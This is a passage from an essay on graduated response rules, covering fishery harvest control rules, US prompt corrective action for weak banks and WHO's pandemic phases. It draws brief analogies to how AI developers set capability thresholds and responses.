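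The design of a sloped rule also involves trade-offs. The permitted catch of West Coast flatfish starts to fall when the stock drops below 25 percent of its unfished size, a lower trigger than for other groundfish, and falls in a straight line to zero at 5 percent. *The performance and trade-offs of alternative harvest control rules* tested this rule against several variants. All of them kept the stock near its target with very little risk of severe depletion, provided the fish bred well at low numbers. The study's cut-off for breeding well was a stock that still produces 85 percent of the usual number of young when only a fifth of the spawning fish remain. For less resilient fish, the most aggressive variant allowed too much fishing and pushed the stock below its target. In general, the more aggressive rules gave higher catches on average, but catches varied more from year to year.

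Catches also vary because boats land more or less than the limit permits. Punt, Dorn and Haltuch (2008), in *Evaluation of threshold management strategies for groundfish off the U.S. West Coast*, simulated rules of this type with errors in the estimates, variation in the breeding of the fish, and gaps between the limits and the actual catch. They found that these gaps, which they call implementation error, were the main cause of year-to-year swings in the catch. Catches can therefore swing even when the formula changes the limit smoothly.

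### What an error costs on a slope and at a threshold

Suppose a stock would weigh 100,000 tonnes if nobody fished it, and managers want to take 20 percent of the fish each year. The true stock is 25,000 tonnes, but the managers only have an estimate. One fishery uses the 40–10 rule. Another allows the full 20 percent until the estimate falls below 25,000 tonnes, and then closes.

| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Permitted catch, 40–10 rule | Permitted catch, closure below 25,000 |
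|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,333 | 0 |
| 24,900 | 2,473 | 0 |
| 25,100 | 2,527 | 5,020 |
| 30,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The two middle estimates differ by less than 1 percent, and no real assessment is nearly that precise. The difference changes the catch by 54 tonnes on the sloping part of the rule but by 5,020 tonnes at the closure threshold, where the whole season depends on chance error in the estimate.

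However, the slope spreads the error out rather than removing it. If the true stock is 35,000 tonnes and the estimates are 33,000 and 37,000, the 40–10 rule permits 5,060 or 6,660 tonnes, a difference of 1,600. The threshold rule permits 6,600 or 7,400, a difference of 800. A manager who is sure the stock is nowhere near the threshold would get steadier catches from the threshold rule.

The slope also fails badly when the errors are all in the same direction. If the true stock is 12,000 tonnes but the assessment estimates 24,000, the 40–10 rule permits a catch of 2,240 tonnes, almost 19 percent of the real stock. A correct estimate would have permitted 160 tonnes. The sharp rule would have closed the fishery in this case.

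Such errors are common in New England. Mazur and colleagues note that in most of the region's groundfish assessments, scientists repeatedly lower their earlier estimates of stock size as new data arrive. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019), in *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented?*, looked back at stocks there whose target catches had exceeded the level that defines overfishing. They found that in many cases the stock would have collapsed if the fleet had caught its target. Similarly, tests that consistently underestimate what an AI model can do would lead a developer to apply the response for a milder danger while believing that it was following the graduated rule.

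### Prompt but gradual

In 2014 the US National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, reviewed the country's plans for rebuilding fish stocks. It argued for rules that cut fishing promptly but gradually as a stock falls below its most productive size. Such rules make a stock less likely to become overfished, and they include a plan for recovery if it does. The Council also favoured managing the fishing rate over trying to reach a biomass target by a fixed date, because managers can control how much people fish but not how well the fish breed.

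The ten-year deadline illustrates the reviewers' concern. If a stock could recover in nine years without fishing, managers have to rebuild it within ten, which may mean closing the fishery almost completely. If the forecast is 11 years instead, managers can add one generation of the fish, say eight years, to the deadline. They then have 19 years and can probably allow some fishing throughout. A two-year difference in an uncertain forecast nearly doubles the time allowed, and the stock in slightly better condition faces stricter limits on fishing.

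Patrick and Cope (2014), in *Examining the 10-Year Rebuilding Dilemma for U.S. Fish Stocks*, proposed smoothing this out by either allowing twice the shortest possible recovery time or holding fishing at 75 percent of FMSY. They calculated that most stocks would still recover within ten years and none would face a ten-year moratorium, but they left out random variation and measurement error. When Benson and colleagues included these, the two proposals generally rebuilt stocks no better than the existing plan and often more slowly, while the 40–10 rule did better.

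So smoothness alone wasn't enough. A constant 75 percent has no jumps, yet it performed worst for several of the fish. Cutting deeply while the stock was still low seems to have helped. In Wetzel's simulations of West Coast rebuilding plans, leaving a margin for error at the start also helped. Plans with a cautious fishing rate rebuilt stocks on time and needed fewer changes, because managers didn't have to respond to every small shift in the estimates.

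### When the line reaches zero

A graduated rule can still close a fishery. For Pacific sardine, managers subtract 150,000 tonnes from the estimated stock and allow the fleet to take a fraction of what remains. If the fraction is 15 percent and the US share of the stock is 87 percent, the fleet can catch about 32,600 tonnes when the estimate is 400,000 tonnes, about 6,500 when it is 200,000, and none when it is 150,000. In April 2015, when the estimate was below 150,000 tonnes, the Pacific Fishery Management Council voted to close the main sardine fishery. The closure removed much less catch than the earlier reductions had, but boats that depended on sardines still had to find other work.

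The Bering Sea snow crab stock collapsed much faster. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game allowed a catch of 45 million pounds in the 2020–21 season, after federal scientists had cancelled their summer 2020 survey because of the pandemic. The next survey showed that most of the crab had gone. The department cut the limit to 5.6 million pounds, and in October 2022 it cancelled the season for the first time. Researchers later linked the collapse to a marine heatwave. The department reduced the limit in stages, but the catch still fell to zero within two years, and much of the warning time was lost because of the cancelled survey.

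Simulations may miss collapses like this. Benson and colleagues acknowledge that their model might not capture abrupt and lasting changes in a stock's productivity. Newer work tries to include such changes. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) tested rules on three stocks whose breeding success changes over time. It found that rules which adapt to the change can leave more fish in the water during bad periods and allow larger catches in good ones. However, managers can adapt only if they notice the change in time.

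### Catches above the advice

Mazur and colleagues assume in their simulations that the fleet catches exactly what the rule advises. Benson and colleagues let catches differ from the limit by random amounts, sometimes with a bias. Neither study includes officials who see the rule's result and decide to allow a larger catch, as some do in practice. Benson and colleagues list managers' inability or unwillingness to restrict fishing early as one of the two explanations researchers have offered for the slow rebuilding of stocks. According to Mazur and colleagues, managers in New England have prescribed inconsistent fishing rates for depleted stocks, and in 2019 the regional council sent some catch recommendations back to its scientific committee.

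In Europe, ministers make the final decision. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found in *Landing the Blame* (2016) that European Union ministers set catch limits about 20 percent above scientific advice on average between 2001 and 2015. More recently, ICES advised a 2026 catch of about 174,000 tonnes for north-east Atlantic mackerel, some 70 percent below its advice for 2025. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on about 299,000 tonnes. This cut the limit by roughly 48 percent but left it more than 70 percent above the advice.

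The mackerel decision fits two opposite accounts of graduated rules. The governments accepted a cut of almost half, which they might not have done if their only choices had been full fishing or closure. But because the advice was a number on a scale, they could also choose a more convenient number and still call the result a large reduction.

US law gives regional councils less room for this, since they may not set an annual catch limit above the level their scientific advisers recommend. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) lists an overfishing limit, an acceptable biological catch and an annual catch limit for every groundfish stock the council actively manages, so outsiders can compare the council's catch limit with the scientists' recommendation. American and European scientists use similar sloping formulas. Much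 of the difference in how officials treat the results comes from who is allowed to overrule them, and none of these simulations varied that part of the rule.

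## Statistical studies and audits: capital zones for weak banks

In 1991 the US Congress passed a law on prompt corrective action, which lists what weak banks and their regulators must do as a bank's capital falls, ending with closure. It denies regulators the kind of freedom European ministers have to set catch limits above the scientific advice. Hundreds of banks have since gone through these steps, so researchers can study how owners and officials behave under a graduated rule. Regulators mostly did what the law required once a bank's reported capital reached a trigger, but at most of the banks that failed, it reached the trigger too late for them to save much money.

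### Why Congress wrote the rule

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages and became insolvent. Their deposit insurer had $6 billion, but dealing with all the insolvent thrifts would have cost more than $25 billion. The insurer let many of them stay open and hoped they would recover. By the time Congress acted, regulators had closed more than a thousand institutions at a cost of over $150 billion, according to Kress in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

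*Capital forbearance and thrifts* looked at the 996 thrifts that fell short of capital standards at the end of the 1970s. It compared the estimated cost of dealing with them at that time with what regulators had spent by July 1992 and still expected to spend. Delay was significantly more expensive, even counting only the direct costs.

*Bank Supervision* (1991), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 commercial banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the shortage. Regulators had many legal powers but preferred to work informally with bank managers. The auditors thought regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO proposed a "tripwire system"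 that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

Congress adopted the tripwires but attached most of them to capital instead. A companion provision covers matters such as management and loan quality. It allows but does not require regulators to ask for a plan to correct a problem, and they have made little use of it.

### The five categories

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets in several ways. The risk-based ratios count most business loans in full and exclude the safest assets, such as Treasury bonds, whereas the leverage ratio counts all assets equally. Common equity is the strictest definition of capital. Tier 1 capital adds certain preferred shares, and total capital also includes some long-term debt and loss reserves.

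The ratios below are those in force in June 2026 under the rule of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Most of the measures come from the statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

| Category | Total / Tier 1 / common equity / leverage ratio | What must happen | What the regulator may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10 / 8 / 6.5 / 5% | The bank makes no payout that would leave it undercapitalized | Move an unsafe bank down one category |
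| Adequately capitalized | At least 8 / 6 / 4.5 / 4% | Same limit on payouts; the bank needs FDIC permission to take brokered deposits | Apply restrictions from the next category to an unsafe bank |
| Undercapitalized | Any ratio below 8 / 6 / 4.5 / 4% | Repair plan within 45 days; no payouts; limited growth; approval for acquisitions, branches and new business lines; no brokered deposits | Take any action from the next category |
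| Significantly undercapitalized | Any ratio below 6 / 4 / 3 / 3% | The regulator takes at least one listed action, normally including a forced share sale or merger and a cap on deposit rates; senior executives need approval for bonuses and raises | Make the bank shrink, drop risky activities, sell subsidiaries or replace its leaders |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | The bank stops paying its subordinated debt after 60 days; the regulator appoints a receiver or conservator within 90 days | Choose another course, if the FDIC agrees |

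A bank must meet the requirement for every ratio to stay in one of the top two categories. Brokered deposits are sums that brokers place with banks that pay high interest, so a weak bank could use them to grow and get into more trouble. Subordinated debt is debt that a bank repays only after its other creditors. A receiver winds up or sells the bank, while a conservator runs it temporarily.

At the 90-day deadline, a regulator can choose an action other than receivership if it records its reasons and the FDIC agrees, but it must decide again every 90 days. It must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after the bank entered that category. A bank that entered on 1 January would have until roughly the end of the year.

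Even then, forbearance is possible for a bank that has positive net worth, is keeping to its plan, is reducing its share of bad loans, and is either profitable or showing a lasting improvement in earnings. The head of the agency and the chair of the FDIC must both certify that they consider the bank viable and don't expect it to fail.

### One bank on the way down

Suppose a bank has $800 million in loans, $200 million in cash and Treasury bonds, and $910 million in deposits. Its capital is the $90 million difference between its assets and its deposits, all of it common equity. The risk-based ratios count its loans in full and exclude its cash and bonds. The bank then writes off bad loans in four rounds.

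| Stage (millions of dollars) | Loans | Cash and bonds | Capital | Capital as a share of loans | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 90 | 11.3% | Well capitalized |
| Writes off 15 | 785 | 200 | 75 | 9.6% | Adequately capitalized |
| Writes off 20 more | 765 | 200 | 55 | 7.2% | Undercapitalized |
| Writes off 15 more | 750 | 200 | 40 | 5.3% | Significantly undercapitalized |
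| Writes off 25 more | 725 | 200 | 15 | 2.1% (1.6% of total assets) | Critically undercapitalized |

After the first write-off, the bank needs the FDIC's permission to renew the $100 million it has raised through brokers. If it has to replace that money with deposits that cost half a percentage point more, it pays an extra $500,000 a year.

After the second, it has to file its repair plan. It could return to 8 percent by raising $6.2 million or by cutting its loans by about $78 million. Its owners go without their usual dividend, say $4 million a year. Any company that controls the bank has to guarantee the plan and could have to pay up to 5 percent of the bank's assets, or about $48 million.

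After the third, the regulator will normally order the bank to sell shares or merge. The bank now needs $20 million to get back to 8 percent. New investors who pay book value (the value in the bank's accounts) would own a third of the bank, and investors who distrust its loans will want a larger share for their money. They may also stay away, because a later closure would wipe them out.

At the last step, closure, the owners lose the bank. The bank can stay in business at every earlier step, so the rule meets the test of affordability until closure, which is also its biggest jump in severity. If the bank's assets are worth the $925 million shown in its accounts, they still cover its $910 million in deposits, so the closure costs the FDIC nothing and the rule works as intended.

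### Did banks raise their capital?

The earliest studies tested whether the threat of these measures changed what banks did. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques examined US banks of the early 1990s in *The impact of FDICIA and prompt corrective action on bank capital and risk* (2001), where FDICIA is the 1991 act. A bank could add capital to meet a tougher standard and then make riskier loans, so they used equations in which capital and risk affect each other. They found that banks raised their capital ratios without an offsetting increase in credit risk.

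That is evidence of a benefit that a study of failed banks would miss, because a bank that builds a capital cushion may never enter the lower categories. FDIC officials later told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. But the result is hard to interpret, because a bank that added capital in 1993 could have been responding to the new law, to the international capital standards that took effect in the same years, or to the economy's recovery from a recession.

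### What happened in the financial crisis

The rule had its first real test in 2007. No bank had failed between June 2004 and January 2007, but more than 300 failed over the next four years, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Congress asked for a review, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked every bank that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

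Of the 569 banks, 270 had failed by the end of the period and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Only 30 were open and in reasonable health. Some of the 223 may have recovered later, since the count stopped while the economy was still weak.

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent at the 25 banks that failed without entering the bottom three categories. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Still, the rule is unlikely to have come close to its goal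 of preventing losses in most failures.

Many banks deteriorated too quickly for the steps to work. Of the 270 that failed, 108 skipped the mildest of the three categories and were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they first came under the rule. Nearly half failed after two quarters or less in the undercapitalized range. A bank that fails after six months has about 75 days to carry out its repair plan if it takes the full 45 days to write the plan and the regulator takes the usual 60 to review it.

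Regulators usually knew about the trouble much earlier. In a sample of 252 failed banks, they had put more than 80 percent on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to 22 percent for later failures, so regulators improved as the crisis went on.

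The agencies' inspectors general also reviewed the crisis, and their joint report, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that regulators had applied prompt corrective action appropriately, but that the sudden downturn and the tool's reliance on capital had limited its effect. Together with GAO's audit, this suggests that officials hesitated most where they had discretion and mostly complied where the law prescribed a response. This modestly supports specifying responses in advance, but a regulator that can't ignore a trigger may still put off the steps that come before it.

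### Why reported capital falls late

A bank usually records a loan at the amount the borrower owes, less an allowance for expected losses. Managers have some discretion over the size of the allowance and when to declare a loan bad. If they are slow or too optimistic, reported capital stays high while the loans lose value.

Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, measured the rule's consequences by comparing a crisis before it with one after it. Their main samples covered 12,658 established small and mid-sized commercial banks at the end of 1985, of which 713 failed by 1992, and 6,590 at the end of 2006, of which 306 failed by 2013. Losses are visible only at banks that fail, and those banks differ from the rest. The researchers therefore first estimated each bank's chance of failure, then used the result to correct their estimates of what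 determines losses.

In the first crisis, the average failed bank had capital of about minus 1.5 percent of assets in the quarter before it closed, compared with about plus 1.5 percent in the second. Regulators were closing banks earlier, at least by the measure in the statute. Yet the FDIC's losses across all failed commercial banks, measured after subtracting any remaining capital, rose from about 14 percent of assets in the first period to about 24 percent in the second.

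Balla and colleagues give a mostly arithmetic explanation. In a crisis, a failed bank's assets typically sell for 75 to 85 percent of their book value. If assets with a book value of $100 sell for $80, a bank with $1.50 of capital owes $98.50 and has a shortfall of $18.50. If its capital is minus $1.50, the shortfall is $21.50. Closing the bank three percentage points of capital earlier therefore reduces a shortfall of more than $20 by only $3. To avoid any loss, regulators would have to close the bank while its reported capital was still about 20 percent of assets, four times the leverage ratio required for the top category.

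The invented bank shows how little the mild steps can save. Suppose that when it closes, its $725 million of loans are worth only $580 million. With $200 million of cash and bonds, it has $780 million to cover $910 million in deposits, a shortfall of $130 million. If the loans had already lost that value when the bank first became undercapitalized, the shortfall was the same then, although its accounts showed $55 million of capital. Cancelling a $4 million dividend at that point is sensible but saves only a small part of the loss.

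Balla and colleagues also found a warning sign in interest that a bank has recorded as income but not yet received. Banks with more of it just before each crisis were more likely to fail, and cost the FDIC more when they did. Some of this interest is normal, because payments on certain loans are due only once a quarter. But it can also grow when a bank keeps recording interest from borrowers who are unlikely to pay.

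Late closure was expensive but doesn't account for most of the cost of bank failures. *When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimates what the FDIC would have saved by closing 433 banks sooner between 2007 and 2014. It puts the cost of delay at up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the estimated $49.8 billion total. It mainly recommends making banks write down bad assets earlier, which would also activate the existing capital triggers earlier.

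### Separating the rule from the slump

Bank failures come in waves, and each wave has its own recession, property market and rescue programmes. Balla and colleagues tried to separate the effects of economic conditions from those of changes in the banks by swapping the banks in their model between two periods. Banks like those of 1985 would have failed at a much higher rate under the economic conditions of 2007–13, while banks like those of 2006 would have failed at a much lower rate under the conditions of 1986–92. The severity of the slump affected failures far more than changes in the banks did.

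The same exercise suggests that higher capital offset the risk from the banks' growing concentration in property lending. Balla and colleagues attribute a reduction in failures to the combination of prompt corrective action and higher capital requirements. They can't separate the effects of the two reforms, because both began in the early 1990s and applied to all the banks in their sample.

The increase in losses is harder to attribute. Neither the banks' balance sheets nor local economic conditions explained it in the model, and a Richmond Fed summary (2015) lists weak accounting triggers as only one possible explanation. *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?* (Ohlrogge, 2025) points to a change in how the FDIC dealt with failed banks. Before 2008, depositors with more than the insured amount usually lost money when a bank failed, but since then regulators have nearly always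 protected them. Ohlrogge estimates that the rise in such rescues coincided with at least $45 billion in extra costs over fifteen years, of which only $4 billion went to the uninsured depositors. If the rescues caused much of the increase, comparing losses before and after the reform makes prompt corrective action look worse than it was.

Government support during the crisis probably biased the comparison in the opposite direction, because it kept open some weak banks that might otherwise have failed. GAO avoided part of this problem by comparing banks within a single crisis, but the banks that did not set off the triggers tended to be larger and to depend on less stable funding.

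No study compared banks under the rule with similar US banks exempt from it during the same slump, which would have settled the question. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026) described the value of bank supervision in general as still "hotly debated". There is firmer evidence that reported capital fell too late to give most failing banks a useful warning.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's capital never fell to the first deficient level. The bank's assets tripled from $71 billion to $211 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their book value. This loss nearly equaled its equity of roughly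 $16 billion, but accounting rules allowed the bank to leave the loss out of its capital.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. It had still been in the top capital category. The five-level rule did not help because its trigger was reported capital, while the danger came from bond prices and nervous depositors.

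Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023. He wrote that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. In 2022 supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that they can't enforce with penalties, but never delivered it to the bank. The review also criticised the looser rules and less assertive supervision that followed a policy change after 2018.

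As in the earlier crisis, examiners noticed problems but nothing required them to escalate by a set date. An AI developer would be in the same position if its tests revealed worrying behaviour that its framework didn't list as a trigger.

### Earlier triggers

GAO surveyed 29 specialists from regulators, research and industry for its 2011 audit, and 23 wanted to change prompt corrective action. Their favourite option was to adjust each bank's capital thresholds for its particular risks, such as a heavy concentration in one kind of lending. Raising all the thresholds came second, and adding a trigger other than capital came third. None of the 29 ranked leaving the rule unchanged in their top three.

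Troubled loans and other indicators could have helped identify weak banks before they failed. At the end of 2007, overdue and other troubled loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at similar healthy banks. GAO built a statistical model from capital, earnings, troubled loans and other indicators, and applied it to data from early 2008. The model estimated an average chance of failure within a year of about 20 percent for banks that later failed without entering the bottom three categories, and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

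A nonperforming asset coverage ratio would bring some of this information into the capital measure. In its simplest form, the ratio is a bank's capital plus its loss reserves minus its troubled loans, divided by its total assets. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec 2016) recommends it as an early warning that depositors and business customers can also use. Suppose the invented bank had $60 million of troubled loans at the start and no reserves. Subtracting those loans would reduce its capital from $90 million to $30 million, or about 3 percent of assets, before it had written off any loans.

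Earlier triggers produce more false alarms. For example, if 300 banks will fail and 7,000 won't, a trigger that catches 80 percent of the failing banks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones will flag 240 failing banks and 350 sound ones. Nobody would close banks on that basis, but suspending dividends for six months and sending in examiners would be much easier to defend. This is a good reason to pair uncertain early triggers with mild responses.

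Regulators have adopted only part of this advice. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, discussed the audit and possible changes in a December 2011 report to Congress, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). In 2013 the agencies added the common equity ratio and raised the Tier 1 thresholds, so a bank now needs 6 percent Tier 1 capital to be adequately capitalized, up from 4 percent. The agencies did not change the leverage thresholds or the 2 percent closure trigger.

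After the bank failures of 2023, GAO asked Congress in March 2024 to consider requiring triggers based on something other than capital. The OCC's rule in June 2026 still used only capital ratios to sort banks into categories, although a regulator could downgrade a bank it considered unsafe.

Recent changes have mostly loosened requirements. Subsidiaries of the largest US banking groups had to pass a special leverage test to count as well capitalized, but a rule that the agencies published in December 2025 replaced it with a separate and generally lower buffer. In November 2025 the agencies also proposed lowering the simplified leverage requirement for small banks from 9 to 8 percent. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", centred on material financial harm. That could leave supervisors with less room to act on problems that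 haven't yet affected a bank's finances.

### India's second test

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, introduced prompt corrective action in 2002 and tightened it in April 2017. A bank could then face restrictions for any of three reasons: low capital, repeated annual losses, or bad loans (after provisions) of at least 6 percent of its lending. Limits on dividends, new branches and other activities became stricter when bad loans reached 9 and 12 percent.

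By early 2018, 11 of the 21 state-owned banks were under the rule. The government wanted them to lend more and pressed the central bank to relax the rule. Viral Acharya, a co-author of *Too many to fail* and by then a deputy governor of the central bank, defended it publicly in October 2018. Five of the 11 banks were released from the rule in early 2019, after the government gave them new capital. Two others were absorbed in mergers, and the remaining four were released between March 2021 and September 2022. A revision that took effect in January 2022 dropped annual losses as a trigger but kept bad loans as one.

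This recovery record is far better than the American one, but the government owned these banks and could refill their capital with public money, which also gave depositors a reason to stay calm. The central bank had also begun a review of loan books in 2015, before it tightened the triggers. The review made banks report bad loans they had been carrying as good ones, so by 2017 the figures that set off the restrictions were more accurate.

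## Official inquiries: pandemic phases and alert levels

US rules specify what bank regulators must do when a bank's capital falls below a trigger. The World Health Organization (WHO) carefully defined each level of its influenza pandemic scale but left most of the response to national governments. In 2009 it declared the top level for a virus that made most patients only mildly ill, and the declaration activated large vaccine orders that several governments had signed years before.

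### Six phases

WHO decided in 2007 to update its pandemic guidance, partly because of lessons from outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu and from practice exercises in many countries (WHO, 2009). It published the new version in April 2009, the same month that doctors in Mexico and the United States identified a new influenza virus, H1N1.

| Phase | What WHO had to observe | What governments were to do |
|---|---|---|
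| 1 | No animal flu virus known to have infected people | Write, rehearse and revise a national plan |
| 2 | An animal flu virus has infected people | Same |
| 3 | Occasional human cases or small clusters, without easy spread between people | Same |
| 4 | Spread between people that can sustain outbreaks in a community | Consult WHO urgently and decide whether to attempt rapid containment |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Carry out the national plan to limit illness and disruption |
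| 6 | The same, plus at least one country in another region | Same as Phase 5 |

WHO wanted phases that were more precise than the old ones and "based upon observable phenomena", according to its description in GMA News' *WHO Pandemic Phases*. It largely succeeded, since two epidemiologists with the same case reports would usually agree on the phase. Many AI capability thresholds are harder to apply consistently.

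The responses were vaguer. Only Phase 4 had a distinctive response, called rapid containment. Health workers would give antiviral drugs to everybody around the first cases and restrict movement in and out of the area. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *WHO Definition of Phases*, the affected country still decided whether the operation was worthwhile. The final step, from Phase 5 to Phase 6, added no new duties for governments.

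None of the triggers depends on how ill people become. Suppose two viruses spread through the same countries on the same dates and each infects 10 million people, but one kills 1 in 50 of them and the other 1 in 5,000. WHO would have declared Phase 6 for both on the same day, although the first would cause 200,000 deaths and the second 2,000. Spread does have the advantage of being quick to measure. Early estimates of a virus's fatality rate are often badly wrong, because doctors see the sickest patients first and miss most of the mild cases.

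### Phase 6

WHO moved to Phase 4 on 27 April 2009 and to Phase 5 two days later. Containment, the only response specific to a single phase, was already useless when its trigger was met, because the virus had spread to too many places. Similarly, many failing US banks missed the mildest stage of prompt corrective action.

WHO then waited six weeks. At the World Health Assembly in May, ministers from several countries, including Britain and Japan, urged it to consider severity before raising the phase further. Spread in Japan, Britain and Australia had arguably met the written criterion for Phase 6 before WHO declared it, which would make the delay a case of forbearance. The hesitation makes more sense given that governments had attached their own consequences to Phase 6, which in WHO's own table required nothing that Phase 5 did not.

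Many national plans used WHO's phases as triggers. Several European governments had also signed advance contracts with vaccine makers, which would take effect when a pandemic was declared. Britain signed such contracts with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter in 2007. The contracts made sense for a deadly virus, because countries that ordered late would wait longest for vaccine.

Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared Phase 6 on 11 June, when laboratories had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries. She called the pandemic moderate in severity and said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully, often without treatment. A government could still have a contract that depended only on the declaration of Phase 6, regardless of severity.

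France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than 6 million people and cancelled 50 million doses the following January. The phase system was not the only cause of the surplus. French planners had assumed that everyone would need two doses, but trials in September showed that one was enough for most adults. In her independent review for the British government (2010), Deirdre Hine judged that Britain's response, which cost about £1.2 billion, was proportionate and effective overall. She recommended that future vaccine contracts include break clauses, which would let a government cut its order if the virus turned out to be mild.

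Describing the 2009 H1N1 pandemic as "mild" also requires some care. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1 virus circulation* (Dawood et al., 2012) puts the total at about 284,000, with a range from 152,000 to 575,000. It estimates that 80 percent of the dead were under 65, whereas ordinary influenza mostly kills older people.

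### Critics and the Fineberg committee

In June 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* published the best-known criticism, by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter. They reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier advice on pandemic drugs had also done paid work for companies that sold those drugs, and that WHO had not disclosed these interests alongside the advice. WHO was also keeping secret who sat on the emergency committee that advised Chan on the phases. That month the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, adopted a report by the British politician Paul Flynn. He accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

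Some critics believed that WHO had changed the meaning of "pandemic" to suit the vaccine makers. In early May 2009, WHO had removed a phrase from its website that described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. Chan replied to the *BMJ* that commercial interests had never entered her decisions, and WHO pointed out that its formal phase definitions had always concerned spread. WHO said it had kept the committee members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure, and it released the names when the pandemic ended in August 2010.

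By then a formal review was under way. Its chair was Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, and Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response* lists the witnesses, who included governments, UN agencies, health professionals, industry and the media. WHO's director-general had proposed the review herself, although with an independent chair, as ECDC's *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations* notes. (ECDC is the European Union's disease control agency.)

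Fineberg's committee published its conclusions in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It found no evidence of malfeasance and thought that WHO had performed well in many respects. It also accepted some of the critics' complaints, agreeing that WHO had handled potential conflicts of interest poorly, kept its advisers' names secret for too long, and failed to clear up the confusion over what a pandemic was.

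The committee mainly criticized the phases for being needlessly complicated and WHO for having no consistent, measurable way to describe severity. Planners had spent years preparing for a virus like H5N1, which killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and they had too few options for a milder one. The committee recommended fewer phases, a measure of severity, and a more flexible approach based on risk. Its most worrying conclusion was that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The World Health Assembly urged governments to support all 15 of the committee's recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

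The committee could question the people who made the decisions, reconstruct what they knew at the time, and trace how a definition in a manual activated a purchase order in Paris, none of which a statistical study can do. Its inquiry is good evidence that the trigger and the response didn't match, but much weaker evidence about remedies. GAO could compare 569 weak banks, but there was only one pandemic in 2009, and nobody can rerun it with a severity scale. The committee also judged the decisions knowing how the pandemic had turned out. Had the virus become more lethal in the autumn, as the 1918 virus did, a later committee might have praised the same early vaccine orders as foresight.

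### Phases without consequences

In 2013 WHO replaced its six pandemic phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These describe how a new influenza virus is spreading around the world. ASSET's *Pandemic (influenza)* quotes WHO's statement that the phases are "clearly uncoupled from risk management decisions and actions at the country level". Under WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness*, each government is to assess its own risk and scale its measures to the severity it finds, which may differ between parts of the same country.

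This fixed the fault that had caused embarrassment in 2009, because a declaration in Geneva would no longer oblige a health ministry to buy vaccine for a mild illness. But it also left the global scale with no specified responses. A government that does nothing during the alert phase breaks no rule, so outsiders have nothing to check.

### An emergency with one level

The International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on disease outbreaks with 196 member countries, provide a separate alarm. WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting an expert committee. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. WHO then issues temporary recommendations, which countries do not have to follow.

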